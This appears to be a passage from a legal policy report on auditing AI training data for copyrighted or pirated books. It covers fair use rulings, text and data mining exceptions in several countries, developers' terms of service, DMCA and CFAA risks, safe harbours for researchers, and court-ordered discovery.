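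An auditor checking for the 50,000 books needs copies to compare with the dataset. Buying them at $15 each would cost $750,000, and Alsup approved of Anthropic's buying and scanning printed books. But purchased copies would only show that the dataset contains the same works. To show that the developer used the files in the named collection, the auditor would need those files, perhaps from a pirate site, to check whether the dataset has the same scanning errors and missing pages. Under Chhabria's approach, a court would probably judge the download by the audit it was made for. Under Alsup's, the auditor should at least delete the files after the comparison, and might still lose the case.

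The first US appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. Its contractors used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law, to write questions for training the tool. Customers saw only passages from public court opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held that the use was not fair because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

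According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court looked past the training step to what the finished product was for. That reasoning helps an auditor, whose ultimate purpose is to check a developer, but it would not help an audit firm that used the data it had seen to train its own product.

Another part of the court's reasoning is less favourable to auditors. ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because they were quicker. The court held that "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," and was not persuaded by the fact that ROSS had taken well under 1% of Westlaw's headnotes. An auditor who copies a whole dataset because that is more convenient than working on the developer's servers would therefore have a weak case, but could still argue necessity if the developer offered only a partial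 search. According to Brinsa, the court also thought that, so far as good faith matters, the attempt by ROSS's staff to get into Westlaw under false pretences counted against the company.

Fair use remains hard to predict. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, the trial judge, Bibas (2025), revised his 2023 opinion and granted most of Thomson Reuters's motion. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that he rejected the "intermediate copying" defence and distinguished *Sega*. But the Third Circuit has found that a for-profit company that published entire technical standards was likely to succeed with a fair use defence. According to Stanford's summary, *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*, the standards had become part of the law and the company's purpose was to give the public access to it. An auditor with a public purpose and a commercial client would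 want a court to compare it with that company rather than with ROSS.

The New York court could still change this. The Copyright Alliance wants it to distinguish the Google case, and argues that the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision significantly undermines the fair use rulings the developers rely on. Masnick (2026), in *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, warns that a ruling against AI training would also damage text and data mining for research. That seems too pessimistic, because the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS by distinguishing the Google case, without casting doubt on it. A New York judge could likewise find that OpenAI harmed the market for news without endangering an audit.

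### Statutory exceptions for text and data mining

Several legislatures have written copyright exceptions for computer analysis. *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) contains two. In the UK, the *Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations 2014* added section 29A to the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. Australia has no such exception, and its government ruled one out in October 2025.

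| Law | Who may rely on it | Commercial use | Lawful access | Opt-out by rights holders | Can a contract override it? | Keeping and sharing copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, for scientific research | Limited | Required | No | No | May keep them securely, also to verify results; no general right to share |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Yes | Required | Yes | Yes | May keep them only as long as the mining requires |
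| UK, section 29A | Anyone, for non-commercial research | No | Required | No | No | May keep them for the research; no transfer without the owner's consent |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone whose purpose is not to enjoy the work's expression | Yes | Not mentioned | No, but the use must not unreasonably harm the owner | Unsettled | Any use necessary for the purpose, including sharing |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone | Yes | Required, and normally not from a copy known to be infringing | No | No | May share them to verify results or for joint research |
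| Australia | No exception; fair dealing for research or study | Seldom | Not mentioned | None | Probably | Only as far as is fair |

An audit should count as text and data mining in the EU. The copyright directive defines this as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", which would include a count of matching books. The closest ruling is *Kneschke v. LAION* (2024). LAION, a German nonprofit, had downloaded a photographer's picture to check whether it matched its caption before listing it in a public dataset. The Hamburg Regional Court held that this comparison was text and data mining for scientific research, and an appeals court upheld the result in December 2025. LAION was building a dataset rather than auditing one, but it too copied a work in order to check it.

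A university that audits a developer as a research project can rely on Article 3. According to White and Bogataj Jančič's *Articles 3-4*, neither contracts nor technical locks can prevent its researchers from keeping a copy of what they mined. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* points out that they may keep it to verify results, so the same team can repeat the audit if the developer disputes it. The directive excludes a body if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. That could disqualify a developer-controlled institute that shows the developer its findings first. A commercial auditor might take part as the university's private partner, though Arthur Cox (2020) doubts that such a partner could get the full commercial benefit.

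A commercial auditor working alone falls under Article 4. Member states must enact both exceptions, but Margoni and Kretschmer's *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions* describes only Article 3 as "imperative", and publishers can override Article 4 by contract or by opting out. Many have opted out to keep their work out of AI training. An opt-out from all text and data mining also stops an auditor from copying the work to check whether the developer respected the opt-out. Publishers could avoid this by opting out only of AI training, or by exempting audits.

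The requirement of lawful access causes the most trouble when the audit concerns piracy. Wolters Kluwer explains that lawful access covers subscriptions, open licences and content freely available online. A developer can give an auditor permission to use its servers, but it may have no right to the books on them. In *ACI Adam* (2014) the Court of Justice held that the exception for private copying does not extend to copies from unlawful sources, and a court could apply the same reasoning to the mining exception. That exception would then protect an audit only if the dataset contained no pirated copies, which nobody can be sure of before the audit.

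Under Singapore's statute, an analyst may not rely on section 244 for a copy known to be infringing, unless the government has prescribed the purpose as one that requires such copies. The government could add audits to the prescribed purposes without a new act of parliament. Japan's Article 30-4 has no rule about the source of a copy. The exception depends on whether the user wants to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in a work, and someone who runs a program to count matches does not. An auditor could still exceed the exception, e.g. by copying a database that its owner sells for analysis.

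The UK exception is narrower than any of these, apart perhaps from Article 3. Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) calls it "very narrowly circumscribed". The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* says the exception does not permit mining for any directly or indirectly profit-making purpose. It also tells the university's researchers that they should never share the copies, although they can normally publish findings such as frequency data. A second university that wants to replicate an audit must therefore get the training data from the developer again. The government consulted on copyright and AI in December 2024, but the official text of *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 29A* still lists no outstanding changes.

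Copyright is territorial, so the law that applies depends on where the copying takes place. A developer with servers in Tokyo could let an auditor run the search there and take only the resulting counts out of the country.

### *Like Company v. Google*

The Court of Justice of the European Union has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, claims that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. An advocate general, who advises the Court before judgment, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommended declaring the two questions about training inadmissible. There was no evidence that Google had trained on the articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of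 a press publication.

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, nevertheless took the provisional view that training involves reproducing works, and that applying the text and data mining exception to it neither conflicts with the works' normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudices rights holders. If the Court agrees that training is text and data mining, an auditor's search of the same data would almost certainly count as mining too. The opinion does not bind the Court, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

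An audit could fill the kind of gap left in Like Company's evidence. Most of the opinion concerns the chatbot's answers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that answers that let readers skip an article can infringe publishers' rights, as can scraping past a paywall, but facts remain free to use. An auditor who publishes statistics about a chatbot's answers therefore faces little risk from this, but publishing a complete archive of the answers could reproduce the articles in them.

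### Courts, inquiries and public authorities

Public bodies often have their own exceptions. Under the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, nothing done for the purposes of parliamentary proceedings, judicial proceedings or a statutory inquiry infringes copyright. An expert in a court case can therefore copy a dataset. So can a regulator that uses its formal powers, because a statutory inquiry includes an investigation under a power conferred by statute. The UK AI Security Institute examines models by agreement with developers, so it would probably have to rely on section 29A.

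The EU's 2001 directive allows but does not require member states to exempt uses for public security and for administrative, parliamentary or judicial proceedings. Germany permits individual copies for use before a court, an arbitration tribunal or a public authority, which fits copying an exhibit better than copying a dataset of ten billion documents.

US copyright law has no equivalent section, but the House committee that reported on the Copyright Act of 1976 gave reproduction in legislative or judicial proceedings as an example of fair use. Copyright owners also have weaker remedies against the government. If a federal agency infringes, or a contractor does so with the agency's consent, the owner can only claim compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, not an injunction. States are immune from damages claims under *Allen v. Cooper* (2020).

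Japan, Singapore and Australia also exempt copying for judicial proceedings. Australian governments may also use works for their own services without permission if they pay. All these provisions help only a public body that already has the data.

### The 50,000 books in three jurisdictions

Suppose the developer lets the auditor search all the training data, and the auditor has bought its own copies of the books.

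| Auditor | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Strong fair use case for a search on the developer's servers, weaker for taking a copy away | Article 3 applies if the access is lawful; may keep copies to verify the result | Section 29A applies if the access is lawful and the research non-commercial; may not pass copies on |
| Commercial auditor | Similar, provided it builds no competing product | Article 4 applies, except to works whose owners have opted out | No mining exception |
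| Regulator | Fair use; owners can at most claim compensation from a federal agency | Exception for official proceedings, if it stretches to whole datasets | Exception for statutory inquiries, if the regulator acts under a statutory power |

A commercial auditor in the UK is in the worst position. It could rely on the exemption for temporary copies by using a program that reads each document, compares fingerprints and stores only the number of matches. But that exemption also requires a lawful use, and UK law doesn't extend it to computer programs or databases, both of which are common in training data. The simplest remedy is to do the copying in another country. A London firm could run the search on the developer's servers in Virginia, where US law would govern the copying, and write its report in London. A university could also take over the search, but only if the research was its own,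 because section 29A depends on the purpose of the research, not on who carries it out.

In Germany the commercial auditor could search most of the dataset but would have to leave out the works with opt-outs. If large publishers have reserved their rights, the books are most likely to be in the excluded part. The auditor could report finding none of them in the rest, but that would fall well short of confirming the developer's claim.

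Most copyright owners would never hear of the audit, so few are likely to sue. The risk of a lawsuit probably matters more because developers can cite third parties' rights when they refuse access. This is a weak reason to refuse a search on their own servers in the United States, but a much better reason to refuse to send the dataset to a commercial auditor in London.

### Published and withdrawn datasets

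If the developer published its training data, anyone could check the claim about the books. But posting a dataset that contains other people's books distributes copies of them, and a ruling that training is fair use does not make that distribution lawful. Authors could also see that their books were used and sue the developer. Matulionyte (2026), in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, counts more than forty lawsuits against AI producers in the United States and thinks producers keep their datasets secret "most likely to avoid scrutiny".

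Even naming a dataset can expose a developer to an infringement claim. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the training data. The authors who sued Meta in *Kadrey* that July relied on that passage. The Llama 2 paper, which Meta released later the same month, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the change, but other developers could see that Meta's disclosure had been used against it. Authors have little to put in a complaint when a developer says nothing about its training data, so developers have a reason to keep the data secret whether or not the training was lawful. Laws that require training-data summaries are meant to counter this incentive.

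Books3 has since become hard to check. It held 196,640 books and formed part of the Pile, a public training dataset that the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2020. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for publishers and authors, had it removed from the website that hosted it. By then several developers had trained models on it, and the removal did not change those models. An auditor who wants to test a claim about Books3 now has to find an unofficial copy, show that it is identical to the original, and defend the download. A researcher who kept the files may not be free to lend them, and one who copied them under section 29A cannot legally do so without the owners' consent.

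Deletion can also be part of the remedy for infringement. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, subject to any legal duty to preserve them. The plaintiffs had good reason to ask for this, but once the files are gone, nobody can compare them with another developer's data. A neutral archive could keep fingerprints of such files before they are destroyed. The fingerprints would reveal no text but would let a later auditor look for matches.

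LAION avoided some of the difficulty by publishing captions and links to images instead of the images themselves. Stanford researchers were able to audit its largest dataset in 2023 and found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION then withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in 2024. But links stop working over time, and a page may change after the developer has copied it, so an auditor who follows the links years later may not find the images the model was trained on.

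A developer can publish its training data in full if it trains only on works it may redistribute. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained two small models on it. Any auditor may copy that dataset, search it and share it with someone who doubts the audit's result.

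## Licences, terms of service and access controls

Few developers publish their training data as EleutherAI did. An uninvited auditor usually has to test a model through an ordinary account, which requires accepting the developer's terms of service. Those terms can forbid tests that copyright and trade secret law would permit.

### How a contract overrides copyright

Someone who accepts a contract can give up copyright exceptions. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit enforced a software licence that banned reverse engineering, even though copyright law might have allowed it. An auditor who agreed to a similar ban could be liable for breach of contract even if the audit was fair use.

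Copyright law sometimes prevents a company from enforcing its terms of service. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts in breach of X's terms. X did not own its users' posts, and he would not let it use a contract to control who copied them. A developer that sued an auditor for copying a chatbot's answers might face the same objection, particularly as OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) assign the answers to the user. A claim that the auditor bypassed a safety filter would probably survive, because a contractual ban on doing so does not duplicate any right that copyright gives owners.

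In the EU, the 2009 Software Directive overrides contract terms that stop the lawful user of a copy of a program from observing and testing how it works. ChatGPT's users never receive a copy, so this right may not help them. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and its terms for other countries ban reverse engineering except where the law prohibits such a ban.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

OpenAI has one contract for individuals and another for businesses and users of its API, the interface through which programs send prompts to a model. The table compares both contracts with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). The middle column is based on the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

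| Subject | OpenAI, individuals | OpenAI, API and business | Anthropic, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | No | No, nor "model extraction or stealing attacks" | No |
| Automated querying | No automatic extraction of data or output | Yes, within usage limits | Only with an API key or explicit permission |
| Bypassing safeguards | No | No | No |
| Competing models | No use of output to develop them | The same, except for classifiers that the customer keeps to itself | No competing products, which includes training AI models |
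| Publishing test results | No ban | No ban, but limits on using OpenAI's name | No ban, but a clause on "reputational harms" |

It is unclear how far the ban on reverse engineering affects an audit of training data. OpenAI forbids attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including its models. An auditor who types the opening of a novel to see whether ChatGPT continues it word for word is trying to learn what the model was trained on, but the data used to train a model are arguably not a component of the service. The API contract also bans extracting data except as the service permits, and OpenAI could cite this ban against someone who recovers long memorised passages.

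Neither consumer contract allows a script to send prompts, which rules out large tests of the consumer products. Trying ten passages from each of the 50,000 books would take 500,000 prompts. The API allows scripts, but a model may behave differently there than in the chatbot, which has its own instructions and filters. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers often cannot verify which version of a model they are testing or whether it matches the product.

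Safety testers break the ban on bypassing safeguards almost by definition. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) states that company policies do not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (trick them into ignoring their restrictions), even to assess threats to US national security. The ban can also affect copyright audits, since a filter that blocks long quotations is presumably a safeguard.

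The clauses on competing models matter to auditors who train software to grade a chatbot's answers. OpenAI's API contract allows customers to train a classifier on its models' output if they do not distribute it. An auditor who wanted to publish the classifier so that others could check the grading could do so only if it did not compete with OpenAI's products. Anthropic's restriction is broader and, on a strict reading, covers training any AI model.

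None of the three contracts bans publishing test results, unlike some database licences, which have long prohibited customers from publishing benchmarks. But the companies could still object to some publications. Anthropic forbids conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to reputational harm, which could include any critical audit. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard terms that stop individuals from publishing assessments of a product, so Anthropic would probably struggle to enforce the clause against an individual's report. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its API but says it may take "appropriate actions" over publications about security or misuse. Its API contract also forbids customers from putting OpenAI's name on their websites without written permission. This clause seems to be aimed at advertising, but read literally it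 would cover an audit report.

### Suspensions and lawsuits

Developers can enforce these terms without going to court. OpenAI may close an account if it decides that the user broke the terms or that their use could cause "risk or harm to OpenAI". The user can appeal, but only to OpenAI's support team. Anthropic may suspend access at any time without notice.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports known cases of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney responsible for the most. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, without warning or explanation after he tested whether its image generator copied existing works. Such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make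 it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney's terms also threatened users whose knowing copyright infringement cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". This is a problem for auditors, who can only show that a generator copies a film by prompting it to produce a copy.

A lawsuit could harm an auditor much more than losing an account. Under OpenAI's API contract, a customer who breaks the restrictions may owe the company lost profits. The contract caps damages at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but the cap excludes wilful misconduct, so it may not protect an auditor who deliberately jailbreaks a model. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover the company's losses and legal fees even for an alleged breach. OpenAI's users generally have to take a complaint about a suspension to private arbitration, although individuals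 can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. OpenAI can still ask a court to stop unauthorised use.

So far, developers seem to prefer suspending accounts to suing. But Klyman and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in seeking to dismiss *The New York Times*'s lawsuit, alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT while researching the case. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a critic of hate speech on the platform, partly for collecting posts in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but the group still had to pay for lawyers in the meantime.

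### Open-weight licences

An auditor who runs downloaded model weights on their own computer does not need an account that the developer could suspend. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason why so much outside testing has used Meta's Llama models. With the weights, the auditor can also record the activations, remove the safeguards, train the model further and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model.

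A model's licence determines what an auditor may legally do with it. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences that permit practically any test and the publication of its results. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, which Tan and colleagues criticise as restrictive and revocable. Longpre and colleagues note that the Llama 2 licence ends if a user brings the model's outputs into intellectual property litigation. A novelist who found her book in Llama 2 and sued would therefore lose the right to keep testing the model. Meta also withheld the Llama 4 licence from people and companies based in the EU, so an audit firm in Berlin could not run the model itself.

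None of these licences covers the training data. The developer can license the weights because it made them, but it does not own most of the training texts. According to Tan and colleagues, researchers with open weights often lack the data, the decisions about what to include and the details of later training, so they cannot verify safety claims or fully understand why a model behaves as it does. However closely they examine the model, they get only statistical clues about the 50,000 books.

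### Confidential data licences

A developer that has paid for its training data may be even less free to show them to an auditor than one that collected them from the web. The supplier's contract may require confidentiality, and it may permit copying only for training, in which case a copy made for an auditor is outside the licence. Both conditions protect the supplier, so the developer can't waive them without the supplier's consent.

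Rights holders want developers to disclose the works they use, but with an exception for confidential licensing terms. NTIA quotes the Copyright Alliance's proposal that developers keep public records of these works, subject to "reasonable confidentiality provisions" negotiated in a licence. Such a record might be complete for scraped works but leave out much about licensed ones. Outsiders can't tell how many data licences contain such provisions, because the parties rarely publish the contracts.

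OpenAI's services agreement contains an ordinary confidentiality clause. It lets the recipient share confidential information with employees, contractors and agents who need it and have accepted similar duties, and disclose what the law requires after trying to warn the other side. If a data licence used the same wording, the developer could probably show the files to an auditor it had hired as a contractor, and to a regulator with statutory powers. It could not show them to a university that had only requested them. The parties could solve most of this problem in new licences by adding a sentence that permits confidential audits, but changing older contracts would require the supplier's consent.

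### Section 1201 and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, may still restrict an auditor who has accepted no contract. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024) explains that the section generally prohibits circumventing technology, such as encryption or password checks, that prevents unauthorised access to copyrighted works, including software. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that someone can violate the section without infringing copyright, so fair use may be no defence there. Copyright owners can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and wilful violations for commercial gain can be crimes.

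Every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office. Supporters must show that the ban is harming, or is likely to harm, lawful uses of a particular class of works. The Office requires proof by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely than not to be true.

For the 2024 round, a petitioner asked for an exemption to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that the council and a group of academics, represented by Klyman and Longpre, wanted the exemption to cover good-faith research into trustworthiness generally, not only security or safety. NTIA, which the Copyright Office must consult, also supported an exemption similar to the existing one for security research.

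The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she accepted that trustworthy AI was important but found that the harm came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201. She thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to address it. A Copyright Office official said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself.

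Her reasoning is convincing for hosted chatbots. An exemption would have protected researchers from one kind of lawsuit, but it would not have obliged Midjourney to restore Southen's account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Office, while refusing the exemption, clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201. A court could disagree, but a researcher accused of using prompts to circumvent access controls can at least cite the Office's view.

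The current DMCA exemptions run until October 2027. The Copyright Office published its last proposals a year before the final rule, so on the same timetable the next round would be at the comment stage in late 2026. A new petition would be stronger if it concerned models that run on phones or in cars, where the manufacturer may encrypt the weights. A tester would then have to break the encryption to examine the model, and the existing exemption allows this only for finding security flaws, not for auditing a model for bias or pirated books.

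### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 allows criminal charges and civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms might count as a crime under the Act.

Two decisions have made it less likely that auditors who break a website's terms of service will be liable under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to create fake profiles on job websites to test for discrimination. A federal district court in Washington, D.C. held that breaking a public website's terms would not in itself violate the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The US Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised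 access only if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not if they use permitted access for a bad purpose.

Under *Van Buren*, an auditor with a valid account who breaks a rule about the purpose of use is fairly safe from the CFAA. However, the Supreme Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can put information off limits or whether a contract can too. A jailbreak is a hard case because the user has permission to send prompts but obtains text that the developer tried to withhold. Opening a new account after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. NTIA observes that *Van Buren* and other cases have not fully dispelled researchers' fears.

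The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The policy does not mention research into bias or copyright, and it does not prevent developers from suing. Developers can also sue for breach of contract when the CFAA does not apply. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit in 2022 that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the CFAA. It then lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the user agreement, and accepted a judgment of $500,000.

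### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise not to use these powers against good-faith researchers. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would not bring DMCA claims, would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, and would waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, review applications for access independently, hear appeals, and reinstate accounts suspended by mistake.

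The legal promise would cover anyone who follows the rules, with or without a university post. Researchers would have to:

- test only the systems the developer has listed
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid harming users, disrupting systems or violating privacy
- stop testing if a flaw exposes other people's data, report it, and delete all copies.

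The developer could not be the sole judge of good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic were the sole judges under their policies at the time. The promises cover any flaw in a system's behaviour, including outputs that the usage policy prohibits.

The last condition suits a leak of medical records better than an audit of training data. An auditor who gets a chatbot to recite pages of a novel has arguably exposed someone else's data, and would have to delete the evidence. A safe harbour for copyright audits would need an exception letting the auditor keep the matching passages, or at least fingerprints of them.

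Longpre and colleagues argue that malicious users would gain nothing by claiming to be researchers, because the legal protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who broke the law or published a dangerous exploit without reporting it would not be protected. This works well for lawsuits but less well for suspensions, because a developer that sees a user asking for help with a bioweapon has to decide immediately. The proposal therefore suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse through their API keys, or that developers could suspend first and hear an independently reviewed appeal. Vetting seems safer for dangerous topics, while an appeal would be enough for someone testing whether an image generator copies films.

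Developers have adopted parts of a safe harbour for researchers, but none of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed gave comprehensive protection. After reading an early draft of their paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic research on model safety. Cohere allows adversarial testing if researchers disclose flaws properly, but makes no explicit legal promise. Anthropic began paying for reports of jailbreaks that work across many dangerous topics, but this does not protect research in general.

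In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties sue them over authorised work. The announcement names Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but not as an adopter. The promise covers only systems the adopter owns or controls, and it can't bind the authors and publishers whose works turn up in an audit.

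Klyman and colleagues want policymakers to mandate safe harbours if companies do not adopt them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress create one for generative AI research as part of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on access to social media data. A statute would bind developers that do not offer a safe harbour voluntarily. It could also protect researchers from criminal charges, which a company cannot do, for example when they get an image generator to produce illegal pictures in order to report the flaw.

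## Court-ordered inspection

A safe harbour protects an auditor who tests a model from outside, but it does not give the auditor access to the developer's files. A US court can order a developer to hand over its training data, or let the other side inspect it, if the data is relevant to a lawsuit. Only the parties can ask for this, so an auditor usually takes part as an expert working for one of them. Nobody can sue a developer merely to check its claim about the 50,000 books, but the author of one of those books can sue for infringement and ask for the evidence.

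### Discovery and protective orders

Before a trial, each side can demand evidence from the other in a process called discovery. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The judge weighs, among other things, how much is at stake, which side has the information, how much it would help resolve the dispute, and what it would cost to produce. Neither side has to hand over privileged material, such as a lawyer's advice to a client.

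A party to a lawsuit can request documents, ask to inspect data, question witnesses under oath (depositions), and ask the other side to admit or deny specific statements (requests for admission). If the developer refuses, the judge can compel it to comply. A party can also subpoena a company outside the lawsuit, but courts do more to shield outsiders from the cost. This matters when, for example, the lawsuit is against an employer and the company that supplied its hiring software is not a party.

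Trade secrets have no absolute protection in discovery. Under Rule 26, the judge can issue a protective order that lets the other side see the secret only on certain conditions. The parties usually negotiate the terms. Orders in technology cases often have three tiers, roughly as follows.

| Tier | Typical material | Who may see it | Notes and copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Ordinary business documents | Lawyers, experts, and the opposing party's staff who need it for the case | Copies for use in the case |
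| Attorneys' eyes only | Data mixtures, licence fees, product plans | Outside lawyers and approved experts, but usually not their client | Copies under secure storage |
| Source code, sometimes also training data | Code, weights, datasets | The same people, in an inspection room | No internet or personal devices, a limited number of printed pages, no copying of code into notes |

Each side names its experts in advance, and the other side can object to them, for example because an expert also works for a competitor. A novelist who sues may never see the evidence about her own book, but her lawyers can read it and advise her in general terms on whether to settle.

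Rules of this kind suit a person who reads a program and prints a few pages, but an expert who must search ten billion documents needs to install software, run it for days and keep the results. Zeidman, an expert witness in software cases, complains in *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis* (2026) that parties with poor arguments exploit technologically outdated orders.

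### The circular demand for evidence

Cen and colleagues examined how these rules work when the evidence is an AI system or an older automated system. They started with a casebook, news reports and cases they already knew, then followed the citations and searched further with AI research tools. They coded 13 cases or groups of cases by the arguments the parties made and the evidence they obtained. Cases collected this way can show how the arguments work but not how common they are, especially because many rulings on access are unindexed in court dockets.

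Companies and agencies that resist disclosure tend to make some of these arguments:

- A general description of the method is enough.
- The developer's own tests or expert testimony are enough.
- The system played only a minor part, because people made the decisions.
- The material is a trade secret.
- Disclosure would violate the privacy of users or other people.
- Producing the material would be too difficult or expensive.

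Half of the objections to inspection deny that the other side needs the material, and the rest concern the harm or cost of producing it. Together they can make a request impossible to justify, because a judge may want a specific reason for opening the code, and the evidence for that reason may be visible only in the code. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof", because a private company can demand a justification while holding the information needed to provide it.

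Some litigants do gain access. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged a formula that had cut their Medicaid budgets. They obtained its training data, its weights and each participant's results, but no accuracy tests, because the state had never done any. The formula drew on a questionnaire, and the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt objected on copyright grounds to its use in appeals. The court held in 2016 that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's support outweighed the commercial harm to the publisher, and let participants use the relevant parts of the questionnaire under a protective order.

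Access can also be too narrow to help. Teachers in Houston sued over software that scored them on their pupils' results. Their expert saw part of the source code under a protective order but could not reproduce a single score, because each depended on every other teacher's data. The judge declined to order more disclosure, reasoning that the remedy for basing dismissals on a secret algorithm was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The teachers later settled on those terms, which protected them, but nobody found out whether the scores were right.

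### TrueAllele and FST

The best count of how often courts refuse to order inspection comes from criminal cases, which have their own disclosure rules. TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, analyses mixtures of several people's DNA. It calculates how much more probable the evidence is if a suspect contributed to the mixture than if the suspect did not. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the defence had sought the program's source code, and the court refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

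The legal standard for scientific evidence made little visible difference. State courts refused to order disclosure of the code in 12 of 13 cases under the *Frye* standard, which asks whether scientists generally accept a method. They also refused in all three cases under the *Daubert* standard, even though it would seem to favour disclosure because it also considers whether anyone has tested the method and how often it errs. The one federal court in the count ordered disclosure, but the sample is too small to show that federal judges are more willing to do so.

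In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court reversed a trial judge's order to disclose TrueAllele's code. The court saw no particular need for the code because the defence expert had shown that she understood TrueAllele's method, which patents and articles also described. The court thus penalised the defence for having a competent expert. It also treated knowing what a program is meant to do as a substitute for checking what it does.

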